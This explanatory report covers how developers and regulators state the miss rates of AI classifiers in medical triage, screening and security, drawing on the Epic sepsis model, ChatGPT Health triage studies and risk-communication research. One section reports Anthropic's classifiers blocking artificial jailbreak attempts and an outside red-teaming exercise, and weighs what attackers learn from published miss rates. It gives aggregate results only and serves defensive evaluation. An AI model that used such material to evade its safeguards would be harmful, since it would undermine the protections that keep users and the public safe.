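The Act is vague because it covers so many techniques and uses that general criteria are hard to derive, as the Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025). A sensible measure for a mammography program may be meaningless for software that scores job applicants. CERRE proposes setting the main categories of information at the general level for consistency. The details would then have to come from standards for each field.

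Developers also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the first date was postponed by 16 months and the second by a year. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where its detailed requirements would not apply directly, but under the final text these devices remain subject to both the high-risk rules and the existing device regulations.

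### What the FDA requires of triage software

US law is more specific, at least for radiology. Software that moves urgent scans up the queue falls under section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. The software's labelling must include a detailed summary of the performance tests, covering how the developer ran them, what data it used and how accurate the underlying algorithm was. The results must include a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. The labelling must also break results down by relevant factors, such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment, and warn of situations in which the software may fail.

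A developer who reported sensitivity for the running example under these rules would give 90%, with an interval from 82.4% to 95.1%. But the regulation doesn't require developers to report sensitivity or the threshold. The factors it lists are clinical and technical, so a breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity depends on whether the developer or the FDA considers it relevant. The figures also come from tests before sale, and the section doesn't require developers to replace them with a miss rate from live use.

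The section covers only software that prioritises cases, works in parallel with normal care and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". A rule-out device, where a miss does more harm, falls outside the section and would have to meet whatever conditions the FDA set for a different category.

For AI devices in general, the FDA has so far only proposed recommendations. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. In July 2026 it was still a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation", and the FDA had put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

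### Safety standards and research papers

Device makers also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the manufacturer has taken all its protective measures. The manufacturer must judge whether the overall residual risk is acceptable and tell users about any significant residual risks, such as a missed haemorrhage, in the documents that come with the device.

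The standard treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so the manufacturer needs some estimate of the miss rate for its own file, but it does not have to give that estimate to users. A one-sentence warning that the software may miss small haemorrhages could satisfy the standard, even if the manufacturer knows that the software misses a third of them.

Researchers have stricter reporting guidelines. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a checklist for papers that measure the diagnostic accuracy of AI. It builds on the STARD checklist of 2015, whose items include the cut-off and the reasons for choosing it, a table of the classifier's results against the true diagnoses, and estimates of accuracy with their precision. Readers can calculate the false-negative rate and the false omission rate from that table. But the checklist applies only to research papers,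 and only to the extent that journals enforce it, so a developer that never publishes a study has no reason to consult it.

| | Miss rate | Interval | Threshold | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Not by name; "accuracy" and its metrics | No | No | "When appropriate" |
| US section 892.2080 | Not by name; "diagnostic accuracy" | Yes | No | Yes, by clinical and technical factors |
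| ISO 14971 | No; significant residual risks only | No | No | No |
| STARD-AI | Yes, from the table of results | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Any that the researchers analysed |

Of the four, only STARD-AI lists the threshold as an item to report, and developers don't have to follow it. Yet Mirai missed 26% of cancers at one threshold and 6% at another, so a sensitivity reported without its threshold describes a device only if the threshold is fixed.

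### What buyers can find out

When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the manufacturer's evidence. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items, such as the source of the training data and the results of testing. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and about a quarter gave a sensitivity.

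These numbers probably make triage software look worse than it is. Many of the 1,012 devices do something else, such as sharpening images or measuring organs, and so have no sensitivity to report. For the triage devices covered by section 892.2080, Thompson and colleagues could average the sensitivity of 82 cleared products. Developers seem to disclose diagnostic accuracy when a rule explicitly requires it.

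Even a published sensitivity may be based on few patients. If one device missed five of 100 positive scans and a rival missed eight, the difference could be due to chance and gives a buyer no good reason to prefer either.

The FDA may publish less about triage software in future. In October 2025, a manufacturer of radiology AI asked the agency to exempt several types of software, including triage software, from the usual premarket notification, subject to added conditions. The American College of Radiology describes the petition in its comments to the FDA and suggests that accrediting sites that use such software could add a safeguard. An exempt device would still have to meet the labelling rules, so a hospital that bought it would get the test results. But the FDA would have no submission to summarise, so researchers and other buyers would lose their easiest way to look up a device's sensitivity.

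#### Why an AUC is no substitute for a miss rate

Research papers have a similar gap. Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of triage in emergency and acute care and found incomplete reporting of performance at specific thresholds. The studies more often gave an AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

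Pooling four studies of critical illness in adults, they found an AUC of 0.874. The prediction interval, the range in which a further study of the same kind would be likely to fall, ran from 0.803 to 0.922. A hospital can't use a threshold-free figure to plan for misses, because it has to run the software at some threshold. If the scores of ill and healthy patients both follow bell curves of equal width (a common simplification), these AUCs correspond to the following false-negative rates:

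| AUC | Specificity 70% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.803 | 25% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.874 | 14% | 37% | 51% |
| 0.922 | 7% | 23% | 36% |

An AUC of 0.874 is high, but a hospital that set the threshold to keep false alarms at 5% of healthy patients would miss half of the critically ill ones. Ashour and El-Banna themselves conclude that a high AUC doesn't show that AI triage is better than conventional triage at the thresholds that matter in practice.

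### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known gap between a developer's figure and a later one also involved an AUC. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, although it had no FDA clearance and no independent team had published a large test of it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation for customers.

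*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and missed the other 1,709, a false-negative rate of 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

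A negative predictive value would have hidden this. It was 95%, only two percentage points higher than a program would achieve by never raising an alert. A patient whom the model did not flag still had about 82% of the average patient's risk, so a nurse learned very little from the absence of an alert. Doctors were also identifying many of the cases that the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

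Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair point about the choice of threshold, but tuning only selects a different point on the same curve and can't raise a low AUC. The definitions of sepsis also differed, which could explain part of the gap.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on when its scores are taken. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the model did little better than chance before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model drew on signs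 that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics. The same software can therefore have an AUC of 0.87 or 0.62, depending on which scores are included, and only the lower figure relates to early warning.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. The new version changed the definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. Local training may well improve the results, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. A single miss rate in Epic's documentation can no longer describe them all, so each hospital has to measure its own.

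### The test of ChatGPT Health

Consumer chatbots can draw far more attention when an outside team tests them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. The team collected all 960 responses within five days of ChatGPT Health's launch on 7 January 2026. Three physicians had set the right level of urgency for each of the 60 written cases, with close agreement (kappa 0.90). Half of the cases had one acceptable level, and the other half had two adjacent ones.

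The results for the cases with a single right answer were uneven:

| Right level of urgency | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The under-triage rate for emergencies is 51.6% (33 of 64), the remainder of the last row. The paper's abstract is easy to misread here because it places the worst failures at the two extremes and then gives 35% and 48% in brackets, which are the percentages the system got right. The rate also depends on the denominator. The same 33 misses are 6.9% of the responses in the table and 3.4% of all 960.

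Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) correctly reports that the system failed to flag 52% of emergencies, but wrongly reports that it told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the system over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by advising a scheduled appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

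#### What lies behind the 52%

Of the 33 misses across the four written emergencies, 28 involved the asthma attack. The system under-triaged it in 15 of the 16 versions that described only symptoms and 13 of the 16 that added test results. It missed the diabetic emergency in none of the symptom-only versions and five of those with test results. Its explanations for the asthma case included the patient's rising carbon dioxide, a warning sign, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

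The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether the patient faced obstacles such as lack of insurance, and in whether a friend had offered an opinion on the symptoms. Only the friend's opinion had a clear effect, and only in the cases with two acceptable answers, where it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The system under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of cases and white patients in 14.3%. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point difference in one direction to a 14-point difference in the other, so they can't show whether the system treats the two groups equally. A developer that reported only "no significant difference" would be accurate but would omit how large the difference could be, which deployers need to know.

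Medical Economics reports that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but argued that it did not reflect typical use, because the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test allowed one message per case and required one of four answers.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined that objection with other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In their first experiment, they ran an asthma case of their own 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the others. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

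The second experiment, which used the original cases, gave evidence against OpenAI, although this result seems to support OpenAI strongly. Over all 60 cases, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 78.7% when they answered freely. On the four emergencies, the free answers had the higher under-triage rate, although they all recommended same-day care. Across those cases, 60% of the free answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. The test ended after one message, so it couldn't measure what would happen after the patient did so.

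They also found that, in the original data, ChatGPT Health made one mistake on the four reference versions, one for each case, which had a white man, no obstacles and no friend's opinion. This affects how far to trust the 52%. ChatGPT Health was wrong in 15 of the 16 versions of the symptom-only asthma case, and the reference version was the one it got right. The added details may have misled it in the others, but Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could also be luck.

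None of this shows that the product is safe. For two of the four emergencies, 28 of 32 responses were misses, and rescoring would not make that a good result unless same-day care is acceptable for a worsening asthma attack. Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that real users would do worse because they leave out symptoms that the written cases include. The criticism does show that the 52% figure is specific to a particular set of cases and a particular way of asking. Answering OpenAI's objection would require measuring the share of emergencies in which a patient still has not been advised to go to the emergency department after a full conversation. That measurement should include patients who stop replying halfway.

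Later models have done better on other tests, but the tests differ too much to show that the models improved. In the respiratory scenarios of *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk cases (8%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%), one of them severely. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged eight, three severely. Across all 150 scenarios, each of the three chatbots also gave two to six answers with no explicit recommendation. The researchers counted these separately from under-triage, although getting no recommendation is no better for a patient with an emergency than getting the wrong one.

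#### Should consumer chatbots need approval?

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before launch, as medical devices do. The FDA has begun to consider something similar in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, issued in August (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency asks whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. It also raises under-escalation and over-escalation as separate concerns in tools that advise people when to seek care.

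The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A developer would first test the software, including its safety behaviour, on benchmarks and then confirm the results with clinical evidence suited to the risk. The disagreement over ChatGPT Health shows how much would depend on the design of those benchmarks. For now, the paper only invites comments and does not require developers to report a miss rate.

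### Penalties for false claims

Authorities have acted against developers accused of overstating their products' accuracy. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software invents something serious) of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that when it advertises such a figure, it will explain what the figure means and how it was calculated.

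The claim would have been very hard to support. By the rule of three, a developer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. It would also have to define "severe", since a narrow enough definition makes almost any rate achievable.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case about misses in November 2024. Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners that schools and stadiums use to look for weapons on people walking in. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In one school, a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts. It imposed no fine, and Evolv admitted no wrongdoing.

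Both cases depended on what the companies had claimed. A company that publishes no miss rate gives an authority much less to act on, so this kind of enforcement deters false figures but does not lead companies to publish true ones, and it may even encourage them to publish nothing. The Texas terms go further by requiring the company to explain any figure it advertises, but they bind only that company.

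### AI developers' own classifiers

AI developers also run classifiers on their own products. Some look for requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons, and block them. Others look for users in distress and show them where to find help.

In early 2025, Anthropic published figures for classifiers of the first kind, which it had trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. It tested them with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

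Because there were so many attempts, the interval around 4.4% is narrow, about 0.4 percentage points either way, but it covers only chance variation. The test does not measure how the classifiers perform against people who invent new approaches, just as calibrating a DNA screener on known toxins gives no firm guarantee of how it will perform on an unfamiliar family. The 4.4% is also a share of attempts, whereas a policymaker might care more about the share of determined people who eventually succeed. To address that, Anthropic invited outsiders to spend thousands of hours looking for a single method that would defeat an early version throughout, and none of them found one.

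The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health is an example of the second kind. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared less reliably for people who described a specific plan than for people who did not, although those with a plan are at higher clinical risk. Medical Economics cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that missed 1% of them would miss more than 10,000 people a week. No one is trying to evade this classifier, and publishing its recall would help hospitals and health services decide whether to send people to the product.

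### When secrecy is justified

The main argument for withholding miss rates in security screening and in classifiers that block dangerous requests is that smugglers and other attackers, unlike tumours, can adapt to a published threshold. If a developer publishes which items or subjects its classifier misses most often, attackers learn where to try first.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for an overall miss rate. Suppose an attacker learns that a classifier misses 5% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, he would expect to succeed after about 20. But he can find that out by trying, and the operator protects the system by noticing and stopping him long before the twentieth attempt. He can't use the overall rate to work out which attempt will succeed. He might be able to do so with a breakdown by item, or with the threshold and access to the scores. A developer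 can therefore withhold those details and still publish the overall false-negative rate, the number of test cases and how it chose them.

Secrecy also removes public pressure to fix a bad miss rate. In 2015, ABC News reported the leaked results of secret tests in which undercover investigators carried banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The government replaced the acting head of the agency responsible and ordered new training. Potential attackers also learned something from the leak, but the weakness already existed, and anyone who had got an item through knew about it.

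Disclosure to a limited group can meet both concerns. The FDA already sees manufacturers' confidential data and publishes summaries. For a security classifier, an auditor could receive the counts, the threshold and the breakdown by type of threat, and publish only an upper limit on the miss rate. Vetted deployers could receive more than the public, because an airport needs to know which items its scanners tend to miss before it can direct staff to look for them.

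Such an arrangement depends on what the recipients can check. Epic's customers had the developer's AUC for years, but most could not easily test it, and the figure went largely unchallenged until one university compared the classifier's scores with its own patients' records. An auditor who only reads the developer's results would be in the same position. To do better, the auditor needs to run the classifier on positive cases the developer has never seen, and on enough of them to support the claimed limit.

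## How should a miss rate be worded?

A nurse can misunderstand what a negative result means even when the developer has disclosed every count an auditor would want. The nurse's interpretation depends largely on which denominator the wording brings to mind.

### Four true sentences about one classifier

The classifier in the running example found 90 of the 100 patients with the condition, missed ten, and cleared 8,920 of the 10,000 scans. A developer could truthfully describe it in any of these ways:

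| Sentence | What a reader may conclude | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| "It is 90% sensitive" | A cleared patient has a 10% chance of having the condition | The chance is 0.11% |
| "It misses 1 in 10" | It misses 1 in 10 of all scans, or 1,000 | It misses 1 in 10 of the 100 patients with the condition |
| "99.9% of cleared cases are healthy" | It catches 99.9% of patients with the condition | It catches 90% |
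| "10 missed among 10,000 screened" | Its miss rate is 0.1% | It missed 10% of the patients it was supposed to find |

A reader who misunderstands the sensitivity will think a cleared patient's risk is about 90 times higher than it is. The figures of 99.9% and 10 in 10,000 can instead make the classifier seem about 100 times less likely to miss a sick patient than it is, which gives a developer selling the software a reason to prefer them.

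The evidence for these misreadings is indirect. *How general is the natural frequency effect* explains that in the usual experiment, researchers give people the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and ask how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. The table applies the same confusions to negative results, where researchers have measured them much less.

Even when readers understand a figure correctly, it can leave a different impression depending on whether it is worded as successes or failures. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share choosing radiation was 18% when the figures gave the number of survivors and 44% when they gave the number of deaths. A developer can avoid choosing between the two wordings by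 reporting both numbers, as in "the classifier found 90 patients and missed 10."

### Do counts help people understand?

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) tested whether people reason better with counts than with probabilities. In the probability version of one problem, a woman has a 1% chance of breast cancer, an 80% chance of a positive mammogram if she has cancer, and a 9.6% chance if she doesn't. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer.

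To find how many women with a positive mammogram have cancer, a reader with the counts only has to add the 8 who have it and the 95 who don't. That gives 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They all come from one group of people, so they already reflect how common the disease is.

Sixty students worked through 15 problems of this kind. Their reasoning was correct in 16% of answers when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used counts. When the researchers did part of the arithmetic for them, the figures rose to 28% with probabilities and 50% with counts. Doctors also benefit from counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of doctors' answers were correct when the problems used counts.

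The most common mistake in the student experiment was using the wrong denominator: students gave the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive (0.8%). The equivalent mistake with a negative result does little harm when the disease is rare, because most people are cleared. In the running example, it means confusing 10 in 10,000 with 10 in 8,920. Other students gave the sensitivity as the answer. The equivalent mistake with a negative result would overstate a risk of 0.11% as 10%.

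Replacing "a 1% chance" with "1% of women" did not help students answer correctly. In a second experiment, 15 students gave 66 correct answers out of 540 when the questions used probabilities and 60 out of 540 when they used percentages of people. A developer who writes "misses 10% of patients with the condition" should therefore not expect the benefit of using counts.

Later research confirmed the benefit but found lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. The gain was smaller when both versions included a picture or when the researchers had done some of the arithmetic. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that, in the final analysis, 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with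 counts, a sixfold improvement that still left about three-quarters of readers with the wrong answer.

To find out why, Weber and colleagues asked students to show their working. Many had converted the counts back into probabilities, the method they had learned at school, and then got lost in the harder calculation. Skill with numbers also matters, according to a review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. It puts typical accuracy with counts at 20% to 50% and finds that training and visual aids improve it.

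Distraction may remove the benefit of using counts. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, people solved problems while holding letters in memory. Counts helped when the memory task was easy or absent, but made no statistically significant difference when it was hard. A nurse in a busy emergency department is probably closer to the hard condition.

In all these experiments, readers had to work out the answer themselves. A developer can instead state that ten of the 8,920 people the classifier cleared had the condition, or about 1 in 900. Readers should find that easier, although the experiments don't show how many would still mistake this figure for the share of sick patients the classifier misses.

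### When the classifier itself suggests the wrong prevalence

People also judge how common a disease is from the classifier's answers. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues studied this in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) with 46 people in the UK, most of whom had little medical knowledge. Participants read the symptoms of fictitious patients and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw an AI diagnosis and could change their answer. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

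Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI models. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. They picked the patients so that each model was right 30 times and wrong 30 times.

Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue about 63% as often as a cold. The researchers concluded that there was little base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to prevalence) between these two diseases, because participants chose the rarer one less often. But the descriptions implied a far larger difference. Participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, and the researchers counted that as neglect.

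Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. As they worked through the 60 patients, people using the skewed model also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice. But many seem to have noticed something was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people switched to the AI's answer only 12% of the time with the skewed model, compared with 55% with the balanced one.

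The skewed model diagnosed a rare disease too often, so this experiment doesn't test misses or any wording of a miss rate. But it suggests that telling people the prevalence once, in words, may not protect them from a classifier whose diagnoses keep implying a different prevalence. It also shows why a developer should describe the test data, since the skewed model was 95% accurate on its own training data and 73% accurate on a balanced test set.

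### When a negative result should reassure a doctor

At a public clinic in Singapore, software sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and doctors can act on a normal result before a radiologist's report is ready. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors who had used the software. One recalled from a briefing that the sensitivity was "quite high", and said this gave her "mental reassurance that it's most likely to be normal when it's reported normal".

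Her conclusion was right for the cases used to test the software, where 91.3% of normal results were correct. But it doesn't follow from the sensitivity, which was 93.2%. She also needed the specificity (71.7%) and the patient's risk before the X-ray. Together, these give a simple rule:

odds of an abnormality after a normal result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

For this software, the multiplier is 0.068 ÷ 0.717, or about 0.095, so a normal result cuts the odds to roughly a tenth:

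| Risk before the X-ray | Risk after a normal result |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 12 |
| 80% | about 1 in 4 |

Reassurance is therefore sound for a patient having a routine check but much less so for one with a fever, a cough and crackling in one lung. The 91.3% figure came from a sample in which about half of the X-rays were abnormal, by the same arithmetic.

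The right figure for the clinic's own patients is harder to find. Over ten weeks, the software labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. If it was as accurate as in testing, about 64% of the X-rays were abnormal and about 1 in 7 normal results was wrong. But it may have raised more false alarms than in testing. If only 10% of the X-rays were abnormal and the sensitivity was still the figure in the briefing, about 1 in 44 normal results was wrong.

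Sensitivity can vary with the finding and the patient. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* tested another program at its manufacturer's default threshold. The program's sensitivity for fluid around the lungs was 76.3% in inpatients but only 46.8% in outpatients. An outpatient doctor who had heard the inpatient figure would be more reassured than the evidence justified.

The doctors in Singapore had another reason to feel safe. A radiologist still reported every X-ray by the next day, and the clinic could call patients back, so a miss usually meant a delay. Several doctors told Kuang and colleagues that this safeguard mattered to them. A briefing that explains the safeguard should make clear that the safety of early discharge depends on it as well as on the software's accuracy.

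### What screening programmes tell the public

Screening programmes have had to explain misses for decades. In *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000) reviewed the evidence and found that misses occur even in high-quality programmes. They found little evidence on the psychological effects, so it is unclear how often a negative result leads people to ignore later symptoms. They suggested that fuller information about the limits of screening might reduce the harm from misses.

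The NHS leaflet on breast screening in England has said that screening misses a cancer in about 1 in 2,500 women screened. Like "10 missed among 10,000 screened", this figure is easy to picture but doesn't show how likely screening is to find a cancer in a woman who has one.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as missed. In the MASAI trial, about four of every 2,500 women screened without AI had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next is due. A programme could reasonably exclude tumours that were not yet visible at screening from its count of misses. But the distinction makes no difference to a woman who later finds a lump, and women reading the leaflet may not realise that these tumours were excluded.

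Leaflets therefore usually also tell readers to see a doctor about new symptoms, even after a recent normal result. This helps readers who take in none of the numbers. A notice for operators can help in the same way by naming the situations in which they should not treat a negative result as final.

### Manual, training or screen

A manual has room for the full table of results, the confidence intervals and the breakdown by patient group. A hospital needs these when it buys the software and sets the threshold, but a radiologist is unlikely to look them up between scans.

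In training, an instructor can take staff through the counts and let them practise on patients with different risks. Fenwick and colleagues cite studies in which people learned this kind of reasoning and retained it. A simple briefing has limits. The doctor in Singapore reported learning from hers that the sensitivity was "quite high", but gave no number or denominator. Staff who will see thousands of negative results could instead practise answering the question "Of the patients like this one who have a negative result, how many have the condition?"

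A line beside each negative result reaches the operator at the moment of decision. It has to be short and should require no arithmetic, so it should give the share of people with that result who have the condition. Sensitivity is a poor choice here because an operator could easily read "90%" beside a negative result as the chance that the result is right. Operators may also stop noticing the line, since in the running example it would appear 8,920 times and the patient would be healthy in 8,910 of those cases.

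The three places suit different parts of the message, and a developer can use all of them. None of the studies here compared them directly. An operator who understands a figure may still not act on it.

### One kind of negative or several

Many classifiers calculate a score but show the operator only two labels. The mammography programs that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, for example, mostly scored examinations from 0 to 10, and the studies drew the line at 5, 7 or 9. Everyone below the line gets the same negative result, although their risks can differ widely. In the Mirai data, a threshold of 0.20 clears three quite different groups:

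| Mirai score | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Cancers per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 11,287 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 0.02, up to 0.05 | 29,840 | 46 | 15 |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 39 |

With a single negative label, all these women would receive the average figure of 26 per 10,000. They would learn more from three labels, each with its own figure.

More labels can also confuse people. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of metro passengers' bags. In one version the software said "Danger" or "Safe", and in another it could also say "Warning" or "Possible safe". Zhou set the software to be right for 70%, 80% or 90% of images. These are the shares of reassuring messages that were wrong:

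| Message | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", two-label version | 9 of 58 (16%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 3 of 66 (5%) |
| "Possible safe", four-label version | 7 of 35 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| "Safe", four-label version | 2 of 23 (9%) | 2 of 42 (5%) | 1 of 57 (2%) |

In both versions, the stated meaning of "Safe" was that the software was confident the bag was safe. Yet at 70% reliability, a bag marked "Safe" contained a forbidden item 16% of the time in one version and 9% in the other.

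At 90% reliability, the students told dangerous bags from safe ones less well with four labels than with two, and less well than the software did alone. Zhou suggests that the extra labels add little when the software is nearly always right, and may confuse users. But the analysis covers only 18 of 21 recruits, six at each level of reliability, and the paper explains only one of the three exclusions. At the lower levels, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The result does little more than give developers a reason to test extra labels on their own users before adding them.

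### A model statement

For the running example, a notice can start with the whole group and narrow it down, so that readers don't have to guess the denominator. The interval should be in the same units as the count, and the missed cases need their own denominators too. The notice below assumes, as before, that 20 of the 100 patients with the condition had dense tissue. It also assumes that the developer followed up every patient, including those the software cleared.

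> The developer tested this software on scans from 10,000 adults having routine screening at one hospital, using the threshold now set on your system, and followed every patient for 12 months. Of the 100 people who had the condition, the software found 90 and missed 10. It cleared 8,920 people, about 1 in 900 of whom had the condition. Because only 100 people had the condition, the software may miss as few as 5 or as many as 18 of every 100 people who have it (95% confidence interval). It missed 6 of the 20 patients with dense tissue and 4 of the other 80, but these groups are small, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. These results may not apply to patients with symptoms or to other scanners. If the condition is ten times as common among your patients, about 1 in 80 of the people the software clears will have it, even if the software works equally well. A negative result does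 not rule out the condition, so symptoms need the same investigation as they would without the software.

The line beside each negative result can be much shorter:

> The software found no sign of the condition. In routine screening, about 1 in 900 people with this result had the condition. The software missed 6 of 20 cases in dense tissue. Any symptoms still need investigation.

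## How do operators behave when they are not told the miss rate?

Operators who don't see a miss rate beside each negative result must decide for themselves how far to trust it. They can go by a briefing, the software's reputation and any mistakes they notice. Stating the miss rate is useful only if operators do better with it than without it.

### Reliance and compliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people can trust an alarm. Compliance is acting because the alarm sounds, and reliance is doing nothing because it is silent. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan at once is complying, and one who skims an unflagged scan is relying.

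Compliance makes sense if flags are usually right, and reliance makes sense if negative results are. In the running example, only one flag in 12 is right but nearly all the negative results are, so a radiologist who knew this would expect most flags to be false alarms and would worry little about an unflagged scan. Frequent false alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and frequent misses should weaken reliance. People don't behave exactly this way. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants didn't make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid.

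*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that never missed a failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

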